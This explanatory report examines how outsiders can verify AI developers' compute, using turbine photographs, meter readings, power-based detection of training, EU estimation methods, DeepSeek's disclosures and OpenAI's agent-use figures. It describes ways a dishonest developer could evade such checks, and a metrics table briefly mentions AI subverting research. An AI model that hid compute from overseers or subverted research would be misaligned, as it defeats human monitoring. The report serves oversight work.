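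Epoch bases its estimate of how many chips xAI owns, and part of its estimate for Amazon, on the companies' data centers, so evidence from those sites isn't independent of these estimates.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

A site in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much official records can miss. In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI, now part of SpaceX, would build a huge data center there, which was later named Colossus 1. The company soon began installing gas turbines to generate its own electricity. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, from the Southern Environmental Law Center, gives a timeline. The center represents opponents of the turbines in court, so it is not a neutral source, but its main evidence is photographs.

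In August 2024 SELC asked the county health department for any permits for the site, and the department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs taken on April 9 showed 35. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 were running. On April 24 SELC had the site photographed again with a thermal camera, which detects heat, and the images showed more than 30 turbines running. In June, after SELC gave notice that it intended to sue, xAI removed the turbines that had no permit. The county approved the other 15 in July.

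A checker relying on permits would have found none of the turbines in 2024 and fewer than half of them in early 2025. Ordinary photographs showed how many were installed, but only the thermal images could show how many were running, and those images covered a single day and didn't measure each turbine's output. The power utility's meter would not have recorded this electricity, because the company generated it on its own side of the meter.

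The same thing happened a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a gas plant for its next data center. Neighbors complained about the noise in November 2025. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* presents the newsroom's own thermal drone footage from January 2026, when the plant was running some of its 27 unpermitted turbines. Mississippi approved 41 turbines in March. By June there were at least 57, according to the NAACP and environmental groups that Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) quote in *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says*.

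Counting turbines can't show who is using the chips, and neither could ownership records when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Removing turbines also doesn't prove that a company shut down chips, because it could have switched to grid power.

### Who has the meter readings

Utility meter readings would be better evidence than any photograph, but utilities rarely publish them for a single customer. According to Vercellino and colleagues, the large cloud companies also treat this data as commercially sensitive and seldom disclose it. A developer that rents its chips may have no meter of its own, so an auditor would have to get the readings from the data center's owner or the utility, much as it would seek outside confirmation of the rented chips.

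Governments are starting to collect more data on data centers' electricity use. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed topics that would help check reported compute, including annual electricity use, on-site generation, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and servers. However, no facility would get every question.

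On November 27 the agency proposed a permanent version of its survey, which would cover data centers of 1 megawatt or more every year and have about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, adds that campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would count as facilities. It also describes a separate rule, approved by federal energy regulators, under which utilities would report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a registry of large loads.

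The registry may be more valuable than the EIA survey for finding unreported sites, because its information comes from utilities, while the survey relies on the data centers' own answers. An annual total from the survey would also be too coarse to check a monthly compute report. A checker would need legal access to the answers for individual sites, since a statewide total could easily hide one of them.

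Since 2024, European Union energy efficiency rules have required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year to a European database. The reports list total energy and IT energy separately, so officials can calculate each site's PUE (the ratio of the two) instead of assuming one. The public can see only figures combined across sites.

### What a server really draws

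A checker with meter readings can't just put them into the capacity formula, because that formula uses the maximum power of each server. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, measured what servers with eight H100s actually draw:

| Condition | Power per server |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 kW |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.4 kW |
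| Average during training, across nine workloads | 4.6–7.8 kW |
| Idle | 1.8 kW |

Even the most demanding workload averaged 76% of rated power. Estimates of training energy based on rated power were off by 27–37%, while a model fitted to the measurements was off by about 11%. Mytton suggests 75% of rated power as a rule of thumb in *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, but warns that the range is wide. That advice comes from a talk about the same measurements, so it isn't separate confirmation.

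Suppose a site's AI servers draw an average of 50 megawatts for a month. This figure is invented, and the calculation ignores other equipment. At the rated 10.2 kilowatts per server, the site would have about 4,900 servers. At 7.8 kilowatts, the highest average in the measurements, it would have about 6,400 servers, or 51,000 H100s. If the servers are idle half the time and draw 7.8 kilowatts the rest, they average 4.8 kilowatts, and the site would have about 10,400 servers, or 83,000 H100s.

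Electricity meter readings give a fairly firm minimum number of chips at a site but only a loose maximum, because some chips may be idle. The readings are therefore useful for catching a developer that reports too few chips at a known site. A developer that reports too many can say the rest were idle, and the checker would need records of the chips' use to test that explanation.

### Why energy doesn't give the number of operations

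Going from energy to operations is harder, because the energy needed for one operation isn't constant. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as

$$\text{power} = \text{energy per operation} \times \text{operations per second} + \text{overhead}$$

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, where the data is stored and even the values being multiplied. Many combinations of speed and energy per operation can produce the same meter reading.

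Estimating computation from electricity use can cause errors even when nobody is trying to mislead. Newkirk and colleagues' data include two runs that adapted the same 70-billion-parameter model to new text, processing the same number of examples at each step and stopping at the same level of accuracy. They should have needed roughly the same number of operations. The run on one server used 3.39 kilowatt-hours, while the run on eight servers used 5.43, or 60% more. A checker who measured the energy per operation on one server and applied it to eight would have overestimated the number of operations by about 60%.

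The uncertainty is larger still if the developer wants to hide something. From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chip could have done in the declared number format. That case combines several extreme assumptions that might not all be possible at once, but at least 41% was achievable. A meter alone is therefore weak evidence about a dishonest developer's operations. The limit fell from 116% to 5.9% when the checker could also rerun the declared work and had other safeguards, but this requires far more access than a meter reading.

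### Estimating operations on two chips

Power readings can give better estimates of computation when the developer isn't disguising its workloads. In 2026 a researcher tested this on two linked Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017, using a program that trains small language models on random text. The researcher varied the model's size and shape and the amount of text per step, which gave 88 workloads that kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time. Software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the multiplications.

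The estimator didn't use the program's code. It had three signals: the chips' power draw, how often their memory was active and how much data passed between them. In its simplest form, with power alone, the calculation was

$$\text{operations} = \frac{\text{energy above idle} - \text{overhead power} \times \text{time}}{\text{energy per operation}}$$

The researcher ran each workload 10 times, used two thirds of the workloads to fit the constants and tested the result on the remaining third. Repeating this with 200 random splits gave these errors:

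| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Linear formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The formula did better with power alone, which helps outside checkers because power is the easiest of the three signals to measure from outside. The memory signal may have been unhelpful because it recorded how often the memory was busy, not how much data it moved. The neural network did best, with a median error of 10.4%, but half of the workloads had larger errors. The error grew when the researcher built workloads to mislead the estimator.

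Applying this method to a large data center would be much harder. All 88 workloads used the same number format and kept the chips busy, so the energy per operation varied less than it would in ordinary use. A developer's site may have tens of thousands of chips of several types running training, inference and failed experiments, with one meter measuring all of it. The checker would have to fit new constants for each type of chip and probably for each size of cluster, since the 60% difference in the example above came from changing only the number of servers.

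The readings in the experiment also came from sensors on the chips, through software that a developer could control. According to Vercellino and colleagues, Nvidia's documentation suggests an error of about ±5% for such sensors, which is small compared with the other problems. But a checker who doesn't trust the developer would need separate meters, protected from tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using such meters to check that the workloads a developer declares add up to the total. It lists several unsolved problems, including how to predict the power a given workload should draw on a given cluster and how to build the sensors and tamper-proof enclosures.

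### Telling training from inference

Some researchers have studied the easier question of what kind of work the chips are doing. Training produces a regular pattern in power use that inference lacks. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating this about once a second in a large run. They also pause briefly to update the model's weights, which doesn't happen in inference.

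In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings that chips already produce, such as power and memory use. Their data had more than 1,400 labeled records and over 100 hours of workloads. The classifier reached 98.2% accuracy with one reading a second. As with the V100s, the developer's software supplies the readings, so the method is safest when the auditor has another reason to trust the readings.

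An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. But they tested only one chip, and nobody is likely to put a probe on every chip in a data center.

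A single meter for the whole building would be more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) searched simulated data center power for the once-a-second rhythm of training. They detected at least 96% of openly run training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large training run. The meter must take at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary billing meter records.

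At a false alarm rate of 1%, a site that did only inference would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute samples. The checker would therefore need to combine many samples before asking the developer anything. Other equipment that switches on and off at a similar rate can also trigger the detector, and those false alarms would recur. Finding out how common they are would require testing the method at a real site.

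These methods could help check a claim that a building is used only to serve customers. They are less suited to dividing a developer's compute into categories, because reinforcement learning already mixes training with inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that the two may become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge.

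## The compute behind a single training run

Electricity readings give only a rough idea of how many operations the chips in a building performed. A checker can estimate the compute used to train a single model much more accurately, because that compute depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for making this estimate, and developers may use either of them or a method of their own.

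The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by training time, rated speed per chip and utilization. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 H100-hours. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an assumed utilization of 50%, the run used roughly 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Utilization is usually the least certain input. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts it between 20% and 60% for most language models. Over that range, the same chip-hours could represent 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³ operations.

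The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design requires. For a standard language model, the formula is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations. Developers often treat parameter and token counts as trade secrets, but a cloud provider can confirm chip-hours.

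Whichever method a developer chooses, the Commission wants the true figure to be, in the developer's best judgment, within 30% of the reported one. If the true figure is 10²⁵, the reported one could be as low as 7.7 × 10²⁴ or as high as 1.43 × 10²⁵. Two honest reports of the same run could therefore differ by a factor of almost 1.9 and fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

### Where the six comes from

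When a language model processes a token, it multiplies numbers that represent the text by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter.

During training, the software then compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and works backward through the model to reduce the error. This backward pass does two calculations for each parameter. One finds how the parameter should change, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass adds 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6. If a developer freezes part of the model, the software can skip the first calculation for that part, and the total falls to 4 for each frozen parameter.

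The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text, which takes more computation as texts get longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues calculated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed one, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the detailed version if most training texts exceed 100,000 tokens.

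Counting the wrong parameters can cause a larger error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The checker should count only these active parameters.

### DeepSeek-V3, checked both ways

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough detail about its V3 model for outsiders to use both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training stage, called pre-training, required about

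$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This is a third of the EU threshold. A checker who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so the reported chip-hours allow up to 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek would have needed about 35% of that, which is a plausible utilization.

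However, 989 trillion is the chip's 16-bit speed, and DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* used an 8-bit speed and assumed that DeepSeek had the slower PCIe version of the H800. DeepSeek later described its chips as the faster SXM version in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The choice of speed changes the result by a factor of two:

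| Assumed H800 speed (operations a second) | Most operations possible in the reported hours | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| 1,500 trillion (8-bit, PCIe) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 23% |
| 1,979 trillion (8-bit, SXM) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17% |

The last figure is slightly below the usual range because DeepSeek reported more chip-hours than a checker might expect. This doesn't suggest that DeepSeek hid any, since leaving out chip-hours would have raised its implied utilization. Epoch AI attributes the low utilization to the difficulty of training a mixture of experts, whose parts sit on different chips and constantly exchange data. It calculated that one portion of this traffic could have taken more than 11 days of the 55-day run if DeepSeek had not sent most of it while the chips were calculating.

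If DeepSeek had used twice the reported chip-hours for the same work, its utilization would have been below 9% of the 8-bit speed, which would be hard to explain. But if it had trained on twice as many tokens in the reported hours, utilization would have been 35%, which is unremarkable. If it had halved both the tokens and the hours in its report, the implied utilization would not have changed.

The check therefore depends on inputs that all came from DeepSeek. Outsiders can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek published the model, and Epoch AI recalculated most of the parameter count from the published files. No outsider can count the training tokens, however. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 13.4 trillion, close to the reported number, using a rule of thumb that the best amount of training data is 20 tokens per parameter. This is weak support because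 developers often depart from the rule. One model in the Commission's examples had 60,000 tokens per parameter. The rule would also have given only 0.74 trillion tokens if applied to V3's active parameters instead of its total parameters.

### The dispute over the $6 million model

DeepSeek estimated that training V3, including two short later stages, cost $5.576 million. It calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the low figure attracted worldwide attention and many people doubted it.

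Some doubted the reported compute for DeepSeek-V3 because the model performed better than others that had used more. Epoch AI considered underreporting implausible and found no evidence of it. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and did worse on tests, but it lacked several of V3's design improvements.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) objected instead that the $6 million figure was wrong as a measure of the model's cost because it covered only the final training run. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They added that one of V3's main innovations had taken several months to develop, which required further spending on staff and chips.

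These positions are compatible. The technical report excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" (ablations remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes). The arithmetic supports DeepSeek's figure for the run, but it can't show how much the company spent on earlier experiments or how many chips it owned. A developer could report every training run accurately and still give readers a false idea of its total compute.

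The dollar figure also depends on an assumed price per chip-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimated 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to DeepSeek's total, but priced them at only $2.9 million. Checkers should compare chip-hours first and convert them to money only if they have to.

### How accurate outside estimates are

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to apply both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier research found that the methods usually agree even when outsiders have to guess some inputs, and differ by a factor of two at most.

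These comparisons measure how well two estimates agree, but both could be wrong in the same direction. They also leave out the most secretive developers. DeepSeek's R1 is a harder test, because Epoch AI estimated its training compute before DeepSeek published any compute figure for it.

DeepSeek had turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning. Epoch estimated the operations in the first phase of this training as

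$$\text{steps} \times \text{questions per step} \times \text{answers per question} \times \text{tokens per answer} \times \text{active parameters} \times 8$$

Epoch read about 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per answer from DeepSeek's charts. It took the figures of 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and warned that using 512 questions would halve the result. This gave 6.1 × 10²³ operations. Epoch estimated that all the training DeepSeek added to V3 cost about $1 million, and thought this estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low.

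A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours in the first phase and 80 hours in the second, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $0.29 million at $2 an hour, so Epoch's estimate was 3.4 times too high. Epoch also overestimated the number of operations in the first phase, since the chips would have had to run at 84% of their full 8-bit speed to perform that many. So an estimate with guessed inputs can be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

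Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the original paper because the number would reveal a larger fleet. The disclosed runs used a quarter as many chips as V3, which doesn't support that suspicion. But these numbers also come from DeepSeek, and they exclude its preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

A checker could also infer compute from a model's performance, since models generally improve predictably with more compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks because it needs no confidential data. But this method would have led to a false accusation against DeepSeek, because V3's better design made it look as if its training had used more compute than it did. Performance might be a reason to ask questions, but it is poor evidence that a developer misstated its compute.

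### Why two honest figures can differ

Even with perfect records, developers have to decide which operations belong to a training run. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Work | Must the developer count it under the Commission's rules? |
|---|---|
| Calculations that directly update the model's parameters | Yes |
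| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

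The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Baker and colleagues distinguish model operations, which count each calculation once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of hardware operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8.

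Suppose a developer reports 10²⁵ operations, but records from the chips show 1.5 × 10²⁵ (invented numbers). The developer explains that the chips recalculated intermediate results. Repeating the full forward pass once would bring the total to 1.33 × 10²⁵, so the checker still has to find out what the other 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations were for.

Number formats can cause errors in the hardware-based method even though the Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. If DeepSeek had multiplied its 17% utilization by the 16-bit speed, it would have reported 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, half the correct number.

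Synthetic data, which an AI model generates for training, can change the total even more. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter. If a developer keeps one sample in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, and training on that token takes 6 more. If the generator is as large as the new model, counting generation would more than quadruple the compute for that part of the training. The developer could leave generation out of the total by publishing the data. Erben and colleagues recommended not counting reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledged that the AI Act mentions synthetic data generation as part of training.

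Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. In Epoch's calculation for R1, generating the model's attempts took up half of the operations. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on it took 10¹¹. A developer that counted only the training updates would have reported about 0.2% of AlphaGo Zero's total.

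Discarded runs are simpler to describe but harder to check. If a developer trains five trial versions and releases a sixth, it can leave out the compute for the first five as long as it used nothing from them except what its staff learned. If it made the sixth by continuing to train one of the trial versions, the Commission would expect it to include that version's compute. An outsider who sees six runs on the chips can't tell which case applies.

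For these reasons, a checker should ask for each main part of the total separately, with its parameters, tokens and chip-hours. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report results from both methods. They regard a more than tenfold gap between the results as evidence of noncompliance, but caution that the comparison can't detect fraud, because a dishonest developer can adjust both sets of inputs.

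### Adding up the whole fleet

Compute accounting is a way to detect undeclared training runs by adding up the work a developer reports for its chips and comparing the total with what all the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the basic steps in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data center keeps a register of its chips' activities and lets a checker verify the entries, for example by rerunning parts of the declared work. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

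Declared training runs can leave most of a developer's compute unexplained. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together took about 2.9 million H800-hours. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s, which could supply 88 million chip-hours in a year, or 30 times as much. The remaining chip-hours could have gone to experiments, customers or High-Flyer's trading, or gone unused. A full account would have to cover all of these.

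Baker and colleagues give three options for the comparison:

| Option | How the checker measures the total | How the checker works out what declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Count the chip-hours in use | Divide the declared operations by the most a chip could realistically do in an hour |
| B | Estimate the operations performed from power use and other measurements | Multiply the declared operations by an allowance for repeated calculations |
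| C | Count the chip-hours in use | Count the hours in which power use or data traffic matched the declared work |

Option A is the most practical with current evidence, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. For example, a developer with 100,000 H100s for 90 days has 216 million chip-hours. If it declares 3 × 10²⁶ operations of 16-bit training and actually achieved 40% utilization, that training took about 211 million chip-hours, nearly all of the total.

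The checker doesn't know the true utilization and has to assume a high one. Otherwise the developer could finish its declared work faster than expected and use the spare hours for something else. If the checker assumes 50%, the declared work accounts for only 169 million chip-hours. Although this developer has hidden nothing, the remaining 47 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eight times the EU threshold.

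Baker and colleagues suggest reducing such false alarms by assuming the best utilization that developers achieve in practice on similar work, and by helping less efficient developers reach it. A developer could also cheat by adding pointless calculations to a declared job, so that its slowness conceals another job. A checker would need to inspect the code to find these calculations.

Option B avoids the guess about utilization but depends on inferring operations from power, which is unreliable when a developer may be hiding something. It also needs a rule on repeated calculations. If the checker makes no allowance for them, an honest developer that repeats every forward pass would have a quarter of its operations unexplained. Banning the repeats would solve this but make training substantially less efficient. Option C could expose work that looks different from what the developer declared,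 unless the developer can do the declared work in fewer hours while imitating its usual power pattern.

According to Baker and colleagues, outside measurements of this kind suit cases "where significant error bars are acceptable", meaning that a small undeclared share of compute would not be a major concern. That condition gets harder to meet as fleets grow. An unexplained 5% of a 1,000,000 H100e fleet could supply 438 million chip-hours in a year. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, that would be enough for a training run of about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, six times California's threshold for a frontier model.

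## Staff numbers, spending and the work done by AI agents

Declared training runs don't account for all of a developer's chip-hours. Some of the rest go to AI agents, which now write code and run experiments for the developer's researchers. Chip sellers and power companies have no record of what these agents do, so a checker has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of researchers and the developer's research spending.

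Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Here are the 14 metrics, sorted by whether any outside record bears on them:

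| Metric | Outside record | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks, alone or against people; misbehavior in tests | Outsiders can test released models | How unreleased models perform |
| Compute needed to reach a given performance | Public test scores and estimates of training compute | Whether AI caused the improvement |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Professional profiles, visa filings, job advertisements | Performance, and often which team people work on |
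| Capital share (compute's share of research spending) | Company accounts and prospectuses | Which costs the company counts as research |
| Compute by use | Chip sales, cloud bills and electricity give the total | The split |
| Incidents in which AI subverts research | Reports from outside victims | Incidents that stay inside the company |
| Researchers' time; staff views; AI's role in major decisions; defects in AI's work; tests of oversight; AI permissions | None | Nearly everything |

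A metric can be easy to collect but impossible to check from outside. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as highly feasible, but only the company's employees know whether AI saves them ten hours a week. A list of what AI systems may do without human approval is also fairly easy to compile, but even an accurate list could mean little if managers grant exceptions freely.

Even an accurate figure can be hard to interpret. The number of researchers might fall because AI replaced them or because funding ran out. It might also rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while some essential tasks still need them. Capital share goes up when AI takes over paid work, but also when a company trains a larger model or chip prices rise. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. For example, if inference for a company's own staff grows faster than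 inference for its customers, automation is a better explanation than general growth.

### OpenAI's figures on agent use

By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI inference a day, at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

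In that ratio, 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours, or about one agent per researcher running around the clock, so it does not imply an AI workforce three times the size of the human one. Runtime can also include hours an agent spends waiting for an experiment to finish, so a checker should ask how the developer counts them.

OpenAI also reported how often agents succeed, using an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In a November update, OpenAI added a comparison of agent use with labor costs and a breakdown of researchers' time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by then agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

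An overall success rate can rise without agents improving at anything, if researchers give them more of the tasks they already do well. In Udinmwen's account, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If four fifths of the tasks were checks on training runs, it would be 68%. OpenAI found that the mix of work did change during 2026, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs.

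Tasks with unclear outcomes cause a similar problem, and OpenAI left them out of its September charts. Suppose a classifier can't judge 30 tasks out of 100 and finds that 35 of the other 70 succeeded. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. An auditor with access could have people grade a random sample, including the unclear cases, but outsiders have no tasks to grade.

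### Is the bill for agents plausible?

Dollar figures are easier to test, because the chips that run the agents have to fit within the developer's compute budget. To calculate a total, the checker needs mean use per researcher, which the median and the 90th percentile don't determine. One way to estimate it is to assume that use follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities in which a few people account for much of the total. The spread and the mean are then

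$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(7{,}000/600)}{1.28} \approx 1.92 \qquad \text{mean} = \$600 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx \$3{,}800 \text{ a day}$$

The next step needs the number of researchers. With 2,000 of them (an assumption, since OpenAI's account gives percentiles and ratios rather than a headcount) and 250 working days, the annual bill would be

$$\$3{,}800 \times 2{,}000 \times 250 \approx \$1.9 \text{ billion}$$

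That figure uses the prices customers pay, and running the chips costs OpenAI less. Sacra, a research firm, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, which would bring the cost down to about $1.3 billion. The margin on sales to software developers alone may be higher, which would lower the cost further.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, half of its total compute spending. The agents' cost would be 16% of that, but this compares August 2026 use with 2025 spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that also goes to research, agents would account for about 5% of a $25 billion research budget, so OpenAI's figures are plausible.

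This estimate is weakest for the heaviest users. Under the lognormal curve, the top 1% of researchers account for about a third of all use and average nearly $130,000 a day each. Udinmwen reports that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day in November. If nobody used more than that in August either, cutting the curve off at $23,000 would lower the mean to about $2,500. If $23,000 was the 90th percentile in November, use at that percentile had more than tripled since August.

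The checker can also set limits on the mean without assuming the distribution's shape. At least half of the researchers used $600 or more, and at least a tenth used $7,000 or more, so the mean is at least $940 (0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000). The maximum was $23,000, so the mean is at most $5,400 (0.5 × $600 + 0.4 × $7,000 + 0.1 × $23,000).

These limits and the budget together reject some claims and let others pass. The table uses 2,000 researchers, a cost of two thirds of the customer price and a $25 billion research budget:

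| Claim about agent use | What it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is $100,000 a day | A cost of $33 billion a year, more than the whole research budget | Rejected |
| Agents use half of all research compute | The top tenth of researchers average at least $344,000 a day each | Rejected if $23,000 was the maximum |
| The mean is $5,000 a day | 7% of the research budget | Passes |
| The mean is $1,000 a day | 1.3% of the research budget | Passes |
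| The total is $300 million a year at customer prices | A mean of $600, below the $940 minimum | Rejected, because it contradicts the percentiles |

The budget alone is a very weak test. It rules out only means above $75,000 a day, so a developer could overstate its agent use by a factor of almost 20 and still pass. It sets no minimum, because the developer can always say that the rest of the compute went to experiments. The percentiles do set a minimum, but they also come from the developer, so a developer that wanted to look less automated could scale down all its figures by the same factor and this test would not detect it.

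Dividing the estimated mean of $3,800 by 3.1 workdays, or 24.8 hours, gives about $150 per agent-hour. The lower and upper limits on the mean give $38 and $218. An outsider can check this by buying access to the same models, running an agent on research-like tasks and measuring the cost per hour. A result of $2 or $2,000 would mean that OpenAI's dollar and hour figures are inconsistent, or that its agents work very differently from the ones it sells.

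All of these are annual rates based on use in August, so they are a poor guide to total use over the year before. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use among its research staff was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. That figure counts tokens, but if use measured in dollars had also grown at this pace through August, it would total only about $270 million for the previous twelve months, a seventh of the $1.9 billion annual rate. A checker who compared a developer's annual total with a rate based on a single month could therefore find a sevenfold difference even if neither figure was misstated.

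### Counting researchers from outside

The assumed 2,000 researchers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would double or halve the bill. Chan and colleagues point out that outsiders can learn something about headcount and hiring from sites like LinkedIn. But people write their own profiles, and some people update theirs late or don't have one. OpenAI and Anthropic also give many researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", so a profile often doesn't show what someone works on.

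Visa filings are more reliable for the people they cover, because employers face penalties for false statements. A US employer hiring someone on an H-1B visa must file an application with the Department of Labor, which publishes the job title, wage and place of work. The filings are better evidence of pay than of headcount, because they leave out citizens and permanent residents, one application can cover several positions, and a company may file again for the same person or never make the hire.

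Job advertisements are the weakest of the three. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-tracking service, listed 749 open positions on 33 teams on August 21, 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. An advertisement that old is probably a standing call for applicants rather than a single vacancy. The tracker also groups 55 positions as "filled or pulled", so the count doesn't show how many led to hires.

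Company accounts can at least put an upper limit on the number of researchers. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, according to TechSpot. That left $8.59 billion for everything else. If the average research employee cost $1 million a year including stock (an invented figure), OpenAI could have paid for at most 8,600 of them. Agents for that many researchers would cost only $5.4 billion a year, well within the $25 billion budget, so a more accurate headcount wouldn't make the budget test much stronger.

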